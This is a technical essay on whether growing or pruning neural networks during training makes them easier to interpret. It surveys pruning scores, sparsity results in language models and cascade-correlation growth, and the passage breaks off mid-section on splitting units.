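# Whether growing and pruning neural networks during training makes them easier to interpret

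## The argument that a smaller network is easier to understand

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many copies of one simple calculation. People design its overall layout, but its behaviour depends on many numbers that an automatic procedure called training sets by working through examples. Neural networks can recognise objects in photographs and write text and computer code. Their makers can measure how often the answers are right, but mostly cannot explain how a network arrived at them.

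One proposal for narrowing that gap, dating back at least to the late 1980s, is to change a network's structure during training. Growing adds parts to a network that starts small, while pruning removes parts from one that starts larger than its task requires. Either method should leave a network with few unnecessary parts, which a person should have a better chance of understanding.

### Units, weights and training

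The parts in question are units and weights. A unit, which many papers call a neuron, computes one number (its activation) from the numbers it receives. A weight is a number attached to the connection between two units, and it sets how strongly one acts on the other. In the layout that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), input units hold the data, such as the brightness of each pixel, and output units hold the answer. Between them lie one or more layers of hidden units. Each unit *j* multiplies the activation *y* of every unit that feeds it by the weight on that connection, and adds up the results:

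$$x_j = \sum_i y_i w_{ji}$$

The unit then passes this total through a fixed function to get its activation. In many recent networks the function is the ReLU, which turns a negative total into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The total also includes a constant called the bias, which sets how much input the unit needs before it becomes active.

Training usually starts from small random weights. The procedure runs the examples through the network and adds up the squared differences between the actual and correct outputs to get the error. Calculus then gives a slope for each weight, which is how fast the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope and repeats the cycle many times. The examples determine what the input and output units mean, but hidden units have no assigned meaning and end up computing whatever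 lowered the error.

Even small networks have many weights. An example network in the textbook *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) has two inputs, hidden layers of fifty and ten units, and one output, which gives it 671 weights, counting biases. Removing a connection means holding its weight at zero permanently. Removing a unit means removing every weight into and out of it, which in this network is 52 weights for a unit in the layer of ten and 13 for a unit in the layer of fifty. *Skeletonization*, an early pruning paper by Mozer and Smolensky, pictures a valve on each unit's output that lets the unit work as usual when fully open and stops it from influencing the rest of the network when fully closed. Adding a unit means connecting a new one with fresh weights and continuing to train. Pruning methods differ in how they rank parts for removal, and growth methods differ in when and where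 they add parts. After pruning, the remaining weights usually need further training to recover lost accuracy.

### Why people have wanted networks they can read

Mozer and Smolensky wrote that all one can see inside a network is "a big pile of goo". They hoped that removing the least useful units would leave a network that a person could describe with a few rules, such as "answer yes whenever A and B are both on". Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, noted that critics often faulted networks for being hard to understand, and also proposed compact sets of if-then rules as a remedy. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some means of explaining their outputs.

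Many people who pruned networks cared less about readability than about other benefits: smaller networks run faster and often do better on new data. Reed and Marks list easier interpretation as a possible side benefit, because a small network has less opportunity to spread one function over many units. In an older and gentler version of the idea, Rumelhart and colleagues shrank every weight in one of their networks by 0.2% after each update, expressly to make the weights easier to interpret. Under that rule, a weight stays large only if it keeps helping to reduce the error.

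According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), most of the demand for interpretability arises because accuracy scores leave out things that people care about. The paper retells a case from Caruana and colleagues, in which a model predicting death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The data supported the prediction, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that lowered their risk, and the model's test score would not have revealed the problem.

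Language models have made the worry larger. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) write that "we still understand very little about how they work". They propose a descendant of pruning that forces most of the weights to be zero during training, so that each unit has only a few connections to trace. Researchers in their field, mechanistic interpretability, want to recover the algorithm a network runs, whereas earlier researchers would often have settled for a handful of rules that matched its behaviour.

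### Features, shared units and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses. In a network that classifies photographs, a feature might be a curve at a particular angle or a floppy ear. Features are hard to define precisely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers counting any function of the input as a feature, but this would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". It also considers counting only properties that humans understand, but this would exclude anything a network might discover before we do. The paper works with a third definition, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own unit, and concedes that this is slightly circular.

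A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit in a language model that might respond to city names, date formats and bits of programming code. Polysemantic units also make weights harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, and a reader cannot tell from the weight which of them matter.

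In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by letting features share units. For example, two units can represent five features as five directions spread evenly around a plane. Most of these directions combine both units, so each unit takes part in several features. This works as long as the features seldom occur together, because the network then seldom has to tell overlapping signals apart. Olah and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next layer spreads "car" over units that mainly detect dogs.

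Polysemanticity is an observation about a unit, and superposition is one possible explanation of it. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes the two, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that can reproduce one behaviour when the rest of the network is neutralised. For example, the car detector just mentioned receives input from units that detect windows in the upper part of the image and units that detect wheels in the lower part. All these units and the weights between them form a small circuit for "car". Olah and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any group of linked features and the weights between them. Applying the stricter definition requires a way to neutralise the rest of the network.

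Researchers studying sparse language models usually remove a unit by mean ablation, which fixes its activation at its average over a large body of data. This keeps the activation at a plausible value but removes any information it carried about the current input. Setting the activation to zero would be a cruder test, since other units may depend on the steady part of the signal. Mozer and Smolensky had already noticed that a bias could do the job of a unit with nearly constant activity.

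### Five meanings of "simpler"

Lipton argued that the word "interpretability" covers several different ideas, and the word "simplicity", the property that is supposed to produce it, does too. A network can be simpler because it has fewer units or fewer connections, or because each unit has one meaning that a reader can name. It can also be simpler because each decision depends on fewer parts, whatever the size of the whole network, or because there is a shorter accurate description of what the network computes.

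A short description of a network also has to be true, since it is easy to write a short one that is wrong. It also matters who the description is for. Hinton and van Camp's *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* treats simplicity as the amount of information in the weights, so the description it measures is one for a machine to decode. A network could have a short description in that sense and still have none in words that a person would recognise as an explanation.

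A model can fit one of these meanings and not another. Lipton's example is the decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, each depending on the last answer. A tree that puts every case through ten yes-or-no questions can contain 1,023 different questions. That is too many to hold in mind at once, but a person can check the ten behind a single decision. A decade later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's term "simulatable" for the more demanding standard, which a model meets if a human can inspect all of it at once and calculate its output.

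The number of units and the number of connections can also change independently. Gao and colleagues can widen a network by adding units while holding the number of nonzero weights exactly constant. The wider network is larger when measured in units but not in connections, and each unit has fewer connections on average.

A network can be small and easy to describe and still have hidden units with no natural name. One from Rumelhart and colleagues has six inputs, each on or off, and two hidden units, and it reports whether the input pattern is the same read from either end. The weights into one hidden unit are roughly in the proportions 4, −1, 2, −2, 1, −4, and the other hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed. A symmetrical pattern gives a weighted sum of zero and leaves both units off. Any other pattern gives a nonzero sum and turns on exactly one of them, which is enough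 to suppress the output. The network therefore answers yes when both hidden units are off. Each unit comes on for 28 of the 56 patterns that are not symmetrical, and the sign of a weighted sum is what those 28 have in common.

Superposition poses a more troubling problem for this argument, because it suggests that individual units may be harder to interpret when a network has fewer of them. Elhage and colleagues conjecture that trained networks are in effect noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) similarly suggests that a network full of polysemantic units may be a compressed version of a hypothetical larger network with one concept per unit. If so, the larger network would be easier to interpret unit by unit.

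### The argument in five premises

People who prune or grow networks in order to understand them seldom write out the whole argument. Assembled from the hopes described above, it runs like this:

1. Growth or pruning finds a smaller network that is as accurate as the larger one.
2. In the smaller network, each unit has a clearer meaning.
3. Each of its decisions depends on fewer parts.
4. The parts that a reader singles out are the parts the network uses.
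5. Reading those parts is enough to check the network.

If all five claims hold, a person can check a grown or pruned network by reading it. The claims are separate, and evidence for one may not support the next.

The requirement that the smaller network be "as accurate" matters more than it seems to. Mozer and Smolensky did not insist on it; they thought one might prefer a simple network that is right on 95% of cases to a complex one that is right on all of them. In one of their examples, there are four on-off inputs, and the correct answer is yes if A and B are both on, or if all four inputs are off. Without the all-off exception, the rule is simpler and still right on 15 of the 16 possible inputs. That is a fair trade for someone who wants the gist, but the simpler rule describes a different function from the one the original network computes, and the case it gets wrong may be an important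 one.

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, set out two opposing hypotheses about whether pruning makes a network's units clearer. The first is that surplus parameters obscure the simpler function the network has learned, so removing them reveals it. The second is that a large network has room to represent many recognisable concepts in a detectable form, and pruning forces it to compress them into a form that is harder to recognise. Both are plausible, and which one applies presumably depends on what the removed parts were doing. Little is lost if they were duplicates, but if they carried distinct features that the task still needs, the remaining units have to take on those features.

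The premise about decisions doesn't follow from the network's size. The total number of parts limits how many a decision can involve, but it is a poor guide to how many a typical decision uses. A large network might use a different handful of its parts for each input, as the decision tree does, while a network with half the units might use all of them every time.

An explanation of a network is faithful if it describes the process the network goes through, but an explanation can match every output without doing that. Lipton points out that people explain their own decisions in words, and that the words are unlikely to reveal how their brains made those decisions. Suppose a network can reach the same answer by two routes that agree on all ordinary inputs. A reader who finds only one route can account for every available example, but will be wrong about what the network does when the routes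 disagree. Having fewer parts might make this mistake rarer, since a second route would be harder to overlook, but it does not rule the mistake out.

Checking a network also takes more than being able to read it. A faithful account of one behaviour covers only that behaviour, and whoever approves a network usually wants to know about the others too. Parts that are easy to see can also mislead. Lipton notes that in a linear model, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or weak immunity. Similarly, a reader who found "asthma lowers risk" in the pneumonia model's weights would have read the model correctly, but would still have needed to know how hospitals treat asthma patients to see that anything was wrong.

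## How pruning chooses what to remove

The first premise is that pruning can find a smaller network as accurate as the larger one. Trying every smaller network is impractical, because even 100 weights have about $10^{30}$ subsets. Deleting one weight at a time and measuring the error is also slow, because each test takes a full run through the training examples. Pruning methods therefore score each weight or unit by estimating how much its removal would harm the network, and remove those with the lowest scores.

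### Scores for single weights

The simplest score is magnitude, the size of a weight regardless of its sign. A weight near zero passes on little of its input, so deleting it should have little effect. Around 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla accepted this as a reasonable first strategy in *Optimal Brain Damage*, but pointed out that it works only if other things are equal, because the error may be much more sensitive to a small weight than to a large one.

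They defined a weight's saliency as the rise in error that deleting it would cause, and estimated it from the shape of the error around the trained network. Small changes $\delta w_i$ to the weights change the error by

$$\delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\delta w_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta w_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta w_i\,\delta w_j + \text{higher-order terms}$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the error for weight *i*, and $h_{ii}$ is the curvature, or how quickly that slope changes as the weight moves. The terms $h_{ij}$ describe how the effect of changing one weight depends on changes to another. Le Cun and colleagues got rid of most of this with three assumptions. Training has reached a minimum, so the slopes are zero. The harm from deleting several weights is the sum of the harm from deleting each alone, so the interaction terms drop out. And the error is close to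 quadratic, so the higher-order terms drop out too. Deleting a weight means changing it by $-w_i$, which leaves

$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2} h_{ii} w_i^2$$

Calculating all the curvatures takes about as much work as calculating all the slopes, which training does anyway.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, which had 2,578 adjustable weights. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting them in order of magnitude. The predicted rise matched the actual rise for roughly the first 800 deletions. After that, the error rose faster than predicted, partly because the neglected interactions between weights added up.

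Curvature is harder to obtain for a language model with billions of weights. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a cheaper score, Wanda, which multiplies a weight's magnitude by the size of the activations it receives:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

$W_{ij}$ is the weight from unit *j* to unit *i*. The second factor, the input norm, is the square root of the sum of unit *j*'s squared activations over a sample of text (128 passages in the paper). Input size matters a great deal in these models because a few activations are about 100 times larger than typical ones, so even a small weight can have a large effect when it multiplies one of them.

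Wanda is closely related to Optimal Brain Damage. Deleting a weight *w* changes the total of the unit it feeds by *wx* when the weight's input is *x*. Half the sum of the squared changes over all inputs is $\tfrac{1}{2} w^2 \lVert x \rVert^2$, which is half the square of the Wanda score. Ranking one unit's incoming weights by Wanda is therefore the same as ranking them by saliency, if saliency is measured by the squared change in the unit's total instead of the change in the network's error. Sun and colleagues compare weights only within each unit and remove the same share from every unit, so a unit that nothing later depends on keeps as many incoming connections as one that is vital to the output.

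Suppose two weights feed the same unit. Weight A is 0.5, with a curvature of 0.1 and an input norm of 1. Weight B is 0.1, with a curvature of 4 and an input norm of 10.

| Score | Weight A | Weight B | Weight removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.5 | 0.1 | B |
| Optimal Brain Damage | ½ × 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0125 | ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02 | A |
| Wanda | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | A |

Weight B is one-fifth the size of weight A, but the error curves 40 times more sharply in B's direction, and B's input is ten times larger. Magnitude pruning would remove B because it is smaller, even though it is the more useful weight.

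All three scores treat each weight as if the others stood still. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, let the others move. For each candidate weight *q*, their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, works out the change to all the remaining weights that best makes up for losing it, and scores the harm that is left:

$$L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}, \qquad \delta w = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\, H^{-1} e_q$$

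*H* is the full table of curvatures and interactions, $H^{-1}$ is its inverse, and $e_q$ picks out the column for weight *q*. Suppose A and B have an interaction term of 0.6. Deleting A raises the loss by only 0.00125, a tenth of the earlier estimate, if B rises from 0.1 to 0.175. B now does part of what A did, and someone inspecting the pruned network would see only the combined result.

With only two weights, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon always pick the same one to remove, but with more they can disagree. Hassibi and Stork trained a nine-weight network on XOR, the task of answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each deleted a different weight. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still solve the problem, and retraining did not fix the other two. The drawback of Optimal Brain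 Surgeon is that it has to invert a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights. SparseGPT applies the same idea to language models one layer at a time, and *LEAP* (2026) describes the descendants of Optimal Brain Surgeon as the dominant family of methods for removing individual weights.

### Scores for whole units

Mozer and Smolensky's skeletonization removes units. It defines the relevance of unit *i* as the error without the unit minus the error with it:

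$$\rho_i = E_{\text{without } i} - E_{\text{with } i}$$

The size of a unit's outgoing weights is a poor guide to whether the unit can be removed, because large weights can cancel each other out or feed units that are already fully on. The weights on inputs can also be misleading. In one test, input A fully determined the correct answer, while input B only tended to agree with it. Training gave A an average weight of 3.15 and B an average weight of 1.23, but removing B barely changed the error.

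Measuring relevance directly takes a run through the training set for every unit. The imaginary valve on each unit's output offers a shortcut. If $\alpha_i$ is 1 when the valve is fully open and 0 when it is closed, the slope of the error at the open end gives an estimate:

$$\hat\rho_i = -\left.\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i}\right|_{\alpha_i = 1}$$

One backward calculation, much like the one in ordinary training, gives this slope for every unit. Because the slope fluctuates, Mozer and Smolensky average it over time. They then remove the unit with the lowest average, retrain, and repeat.

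They also found that the estimate fails with squared error. The slope of squared error is tiny when the network already gets a case almost exactly right, even if removing the unit would cause a large error on that case. In their network for a rule with one exception, squared error gave the unit for the exception a relevance of 0.033 and the unit for the rule 0.029. Absolute error gave them 0.17 and 1.49. The choice of error measure can therefore change which unit is removed first, and so which part of the function remains to be interpreted.

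### Penalties during training

Another approach adds a penalty on the weights to the error, so that training itself drives unneeded weights towards zero. *Information Measure Based Skeletonisation* describes several methods from around 1990 that do this. A penalty proportional to the square of each weight, which Rumelhart and colleagues used, shrinks the weight by a fixed percentage per step, making it small but never exactly zero. A penalty proportional to the weight's magnitude, as in Ishikawa's forgetting methods, subtracts a fixed amount per step and can reduce the weight to exactly zero.

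de Lambilly and Duffner (2026), in *Growing Networks with Autonomous Pruning*, attach a gate to each weight instead. On every pass, the gate is open or closed at random, with a probability that training adjusts along with the weight. The quantity that training minimises is

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha \sum_i g_i$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction error and $g_i$ is 1 for an open gate and 0 for a closed one. Each open gate costs $\alpha$, so a weight survives only if it reduces the prediction error by enough to cover the charge. The same scheme can put one gate on a whole convolution kernel, the small grid of weights that an image network slides across a picture.

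Mozer and Smolensky avoided penalties because they found it hard to balance the error against the penalty. In their experience, training often settled on a compromise that did not fully minimize either. Le Cun and colleagues also complained that penalties needed careful tuning and slowed learning.

### Timing and retraining

One-shot pruning takes a finished network and cuts it to the target size in a single step, which is how Sun and colleagues used Wanda. Iterative pruning alternates smaller cuts with more training and recalculates the scores each time, as both Optimal Brain Damage and skeletonization do. Gradual pruning raises the share of zeros while training continues. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, prune language models this way, on a schedule that cuts quickly at first and slowly towards the end:

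$$S_t = S_{\text{final}}\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)^3\right)$$

Halfway through the pruning period, a network that will end with 95% of its weights at zero already has 83% at zero. One variant of the Optimal Brain Damage score replaces the curvature with a running average of squared gradients, which the training procedure already keeps. Gao and colleagues go further with their weight-sparse models, setting weights to zero at every training step.

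Further training after pruning, called recovery finetuning, can repair most of the damage, but it also changes the remaining weights. An explanation of the finetuned network may therefore not apply to the original network.

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, added a reset step to iterative pruning. They trained a network, removed the lowest-scoring parts, reset the remaining weights to their values before training, and trained again, repeating the cycle until the network was small. They tested this on XOR using networks with one hidden layer. Two hidden units are enough to represent XOR perfectly, but networks that started with two randomly initialised units found the right solution in only 49.1% of trials. Starting with ten units and pruning to two over several rounds raised this to 91.5%, compared with 82.4% when pruning in one round. On larger tasks, pruned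 networks trained more slowly and were less accurate when their remaining weights were given new random starting values instead of their original ones.

Frankle and Carbin propose that a large network contains many small ones, and that training succeeds if at least one of them starts with favourable weights. A larger network is more likely to contain one, just as buying more lottery tickets improves the odds of winning. If they are right, the small network that pruning uncovers depends partly on luck as well as on the task, and a different random start might have left a different one to interpret.

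### What unstructured and structured pruning leave behind

Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, and structured pruning removes whole units, attention heads or layers. *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds to the same model design, Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights in 32 layers. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and a block of 14,336 hidden units. Each layer passes the next a list of 4,096 numbers for each word. Every method in the table leaves about 4.5 billion nonzero weights.

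| Method | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Numbers passed between layers | Hidden units per layer | Share of weights at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 0% |
| Minitron-depth | 16 | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 0% |
| Minitron-width | 32 | 32 | 3,072 | 9,216 | 0% |
| FLAP | 32 | 20 | 4,096 | 6,656 | 0% |
| Wanda | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 50% |

Unstructured pruning reduces the number of connections between hidden units but keeps the units themselves. After pruning with Wanda, a person studying the units one by one still has all 458,752 to examine, though each has fewer connections to trace. Structured pruning reduces the number of units. Minitron-depth halves it, but each remaining unit keeps all its connections to its neighbours. A compromise, 2:4 pruning, keeps at most two of every four adjacent weights so that graphics chips can process the network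 quickly. For someone interpreting the network, the result is much like that of unstructured pruning.

Both structured and unstructured pruning can hurt accuracy, but structured pruning without finetuning is more likely to do so, according to *SpenseGPT* (2026). *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) tested structured methods on the Qwen3 language models at 50% to 99% sparsity. At the higher levels, most methods either produced models whose predictions were useless or failed to finish.

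### How much can go at equal accuracy

Early results seemed to support the first premise. Le Cun and colleagues deleted about 60% of the weights in their digit network, and after retraining it performed almost as well on both old and new examples. Hassibi and Stork tested their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, on the MONK's problems, three artificial classification tasks. It exactly matched the accuracy of earlier networks with 14 weights instead of 58, 15 instead of 39, and 4 instead of 39. Hassibi and Stork suggested that this might answer the complaint that networks are "unintelligible". In 2018, Frankle and Carbin removed up to 98% of the weights from a digit classifier without losing accuracy.

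These results are old and come from small networks on easy tasks, where large savings are still possible. De Lambilly and Duffner, whose method also adds units during training, report 99.44% accuracy on handwritten digits with about 6,200 weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they report 92.2% with about 158,000 weights.

Networks trained on harder tasks can lose fewer weights before their accuracy drops. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned and then finetuned DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The original model classified 83.7% of images correctly. Accuracy was 81.6% with half the weights removed, 80.4% with 70% removed, 76.9% with 80% removed, and 61.5% with 90% removed. Finetuning without pruning also lowered accuracy to 81.6%, so removing half the weights caused no further loss. These figures are averages,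 and some classes lose much more accuracy than others.

The usual measure for language models is perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words, so lower is better. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) reports that removing half the weights with Wanda, without retraining, raises perplexity from 4.57 to 5.54 in LLaMA-2-13B and from 5.83 to 8.96 in the newer but smaller LLaMA-3-8B. Pruning seems to harm larger models less. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the 7-billion-weight LLaMA lost almost six points of average accuracy at 50% sparsity, while the 65-billion-weight version lost 0.3.

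Jang and colleagues pruned much further. The table gives the perplexities they report for LLaMA-2-7B, which scores 5.47 before pruning. The last column shows their own gradual method.

| Weights removed | Wanda, no retraining | Magnitude, then retraining | Wanda, then retraining | Gradual pruning with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 69.91 | 7.72 | 8.06 | 7.52 |
| 90% | 9,313 | 13.18 | 15.61 | 11.60 |
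| 95% | about 14,000 | 20.52 | 21.87 | 13.48 |
| 99% | about 640,000 | 50.40 | 44.52 | 19.67 |

The results in the last column are much better than people thought possible a few years earlier, and Jang and colleagues fairly describe the performance as strong for such sparse models. But the pruned models are still less accurate than the dense one. Even at 70% sparsity, perplexity is more than a third higher, and at 95% it is about two and a half times as high. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, shows the same pattern, with perplexity rising from 5.12 to 6.71 at 70% and to 12.98 at 95%. The sparsest network is also still large, since 1% of 7 billion weights is 70 million.

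In the 70% row, magnitude pruning gives a perplexity of about 44,000 before retraining, against 69.91 for Wanda. After retraining, magnitude pruning does slightly better than Wanda. The two criteria presumably keep rather different sets of connections, yet the retrained networks are about equally good. If the sets do differ, a connection's survival is weak evidence that the task needs that particular connection.

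Xu and colleagues tested whether pruning produces better networks than training from scratch. They trained a large model on 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), removed half of it, and retrained the rest on 50 billion more. Then they trained networks of the same reduced shapes from random weights on all 250 billion. On the average of eight tests, the network pruned by Wanda scored 68.1%, against 67.2% for its counterpart trained from scratch. Minitron-depth scored 64.4%, against 66.2%. The other structured methods scored within about 1.5 percentage points of their counterparts, some above and some below. Given enough data, someone who wants a model with fewer units can apparently train one directly.

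For pruning, the first premise holds well on small tasks and roughly holds in some large models when about half the weights are removed. The extreme sparsity that would help a reader most noticeably reduces accuracy.

### Effect and meaning

All of these scores estimate how much a removal would change the network's error or a unit's output, and the penalties discourage keeping parts that don't reduce the error enough. Zhang points out that neither magnitude pruning nor Wanda scores weights by class, so neither tends to concentrate the computation for one class in one part of the network.

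In one of Mozer and Smolensky's examples, a network had to tell eastbound toy trains from westbound ones using seven features. Either of two pairs of features was sufficient: a long car and a triangular load, or an open car and white wheels. Skeletonization cut the seven inputs down to one of these pairs in all 100 runs, where random removal would have succeeded 9.5% of the time. Both pairs give perfect answers, so error gave no basis for choosing between them, and the rule a reader would find in the pruned network presumably depended on the random starting weights.

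Likewise, a hidden unit that responds only to floppy ears gets the same score as one that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs if deleting either one does the same damage. None of the formulas measures whether a person could say what a unit responds to.

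## How growth chooses what to add

A pruning score estimates how much worse the network would perform without an existing part. Growth starts with a network that is too small for its task, so the part it needs does not exist yet. A growth method has to use the errors the current units still make to work out what to add. It also has to determine when to add a unit, where to put it, and what its starting weights should be.

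### Cascade-correlation

Cascade-correlation, which dates from 1990, is the classic growth method. Fahlman and Lebiere (1991), in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, wanted to speed up training, which they thought was slow partly because all the hidden units change at once. If one part of a task produces more error than another, every unit may go after it. They then turn to the second part together and undo the first. Cascade-correlation trains one new hidden unit at a time instead:

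1. Connect the inputs directly to the outputs, with no hidden units, and train these weights until the error stops falling.
2. If the error is still too high, create a pool of candidate units with different random weights. Each candidate receives every input and the activation of every existing hidden unit, but does not yet feed into anything.
3. Train the candidates' incoming weights so that their activations rise and fall with the remaining error.
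4. Install the candidate with the best score and freeze its incoming weights permanently.
5. Retrain all the weights into the outputs, then return to step 2 unless the error is now small enough.

The score in steps 3 and 4 is

$$S = \sum_o \left| \sum_p (V_p - \bar V)(E_{p,o} - \bar E_o) \right|$$

Here $V_p$ is the candidate's activation on example *p*, $E_{p,o}$ is the error at output *o* on that example (actual output minus correct output), and the bars mark averages over all the examples. The absolute value is there because either sign is useful. Step 5 gives a unit a negative weight if it is active when an output is too high, and a positive weight if it is active when the output is too low.

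The score is a sum over outputs, so a candidate that helps moderately with two unrelated outputs can beat one that helps a lot with only one. Fahlman and Lebiere note that one unit can sometimes serve two purposes. Such a unit may well look polysemantic to someone interpreting the network.

### XOR by hand

XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, is a simple example. If the network has no hidden units and its output is a weighted sum of its inputs, it does best by answering 0.5 every time. The table shows the resulting errors and the activations of three candidates.

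| Inputs | Correct answer | Output | Error | AND | OR | Copy of first input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Score *S* | | | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

For the AND unit, subtracting the average gives −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and 0.75. Multiplying these by the errors gives −0.125, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.375, which add up to 0.5. The same steps for OR give −0.5, whose absolute value is also 0.5. The copy of the first input scores zero, as it should, because the output already has that information.

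Either of the first two units completes the network. With AND, the output can compute $x_1 + x_2 - 2\,\text{AND}$, and with OR it can compute $2\,\text{OR} - x_1 - x_2$. Both formulas are correct on all four inputs. Someone inspecting the network would find a detector for "both" in the first case and "either" in the second. Each description would be correct for its own network, but the task requires neither feature, and the two units score equally.

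Other units tie with these two. Any unit that separates one of the four input patterns from the other three scores 0.5, including one that computes "the first input but not the second". If a unit's activation only rises from 0 towards 1 as its weighted sum increases, no set of weights can score higher. The winner then depends on the candidates' random starting weights. Something similar seems to happen on larger problems, since Fahlman and Lebiere report that a pool of four to eight candidates usually contained several that were almost equally good.

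The type of candidate unit matters too. Fahlman and Lebiere also tried hidden units with a Gaussian response, which are most active at one weighted sum and less active above or below it. Such a unit can respond when exactly one input is on, which scores 1, and every XOR network they grew from Gaussian units needed only one. But that unit computes XOR by itself, so a reader who finds it learns nothing about how to break the task down.

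### What freezing keeps and what it costs

A frozen unit responds to a given input in the same way for the rest of training, because its incoming weights never change and the hidden units that feed it are also frozen. This stability helps with interpretation, since a correct description of what the fifth unit detects is still correct when the network has fifteen units. Fahlman and Lebiere wanted it so that a network could learn new material without losing the detectors it already had.

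A hidden unit's response is stable, but its weights to the outputs keep changing, so a unit that counted in favour of an answer can later count against it. Contribution analysis, an early method for interpreting these networks, looks at a unit's activation and its outgoing weight together.

Freezing also makes early mistakes permanent. Suppose every candidate for XOR got stuck, and the best one was a copy of the first input. The algorithm would install it anyway. In the next round it could add an AND unit and solve the task, but the network would have two hidden units where one is enough. It would also have two identical signals for the first input, and any division of the weight between them would give the right answer. Cascade-correlation has no step that removes the useless unit, though using a pool of candidates makes such mistakes rarer.

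What a later unit learns depends on what the earlier ones did. Fahlman and Lebiere's main test was to classify 194 points by which of two interlocking spirals they were on, with each spiral winding three times around the centre. They plotted the response of every unit in one grown network with twelve hidden units. The first six followed the inner turns of the spirals smoothly, each extending the pattern a little further. The later ones, they wrote, "opportunistically grab chunks of the remaining error". A person could probably describe the first six in a sentence, but describing the later ones means describing what the earlier units got wrong.

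Liu, Wu and Wang (2019), in *Splitting Steepest Descent for Growing Neural Architectures*, object to freezing old units because it prevents later training from correcting early mistakes. In a toy problem that called for eight units, their method, which leaves all units free to change, reached a lower training error than one that freezes units after adding them. The two methods also chose new units differently, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. Most later growth methods let old units keep training, so a description of a unit can go out of date.

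### Splitting a unit in two

Liu and colleagues propose growing a network by splitting existing units. Their method trains the network until adjusting the weights no longer helps, then replaces each selected unit with two copies at half strength. It shifts the incoming weights of one copy a small distance $\epsilon$ in some direction *v*, and those of the other the same distance in the opposite direction.

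To a first approximation the effects of the two movements cancel out, because the copies have equal strength and move in opposite directions. A smaller effect remains, and it depends on how the unit's activation curves as its weights change. Let $\sigma(\theta, x)$ be the activation of a unit with incoming weights $\theta$ on example *x*, and let $g(x)$ be the slope of the error with respect to that activation. The change in error from splitting is then approximately

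$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\, v^\top M v, \qquad M = \text{average over } x \text{ of } g(x)\,\nabla^2_\theta\, \sigma(\theta, x)$$

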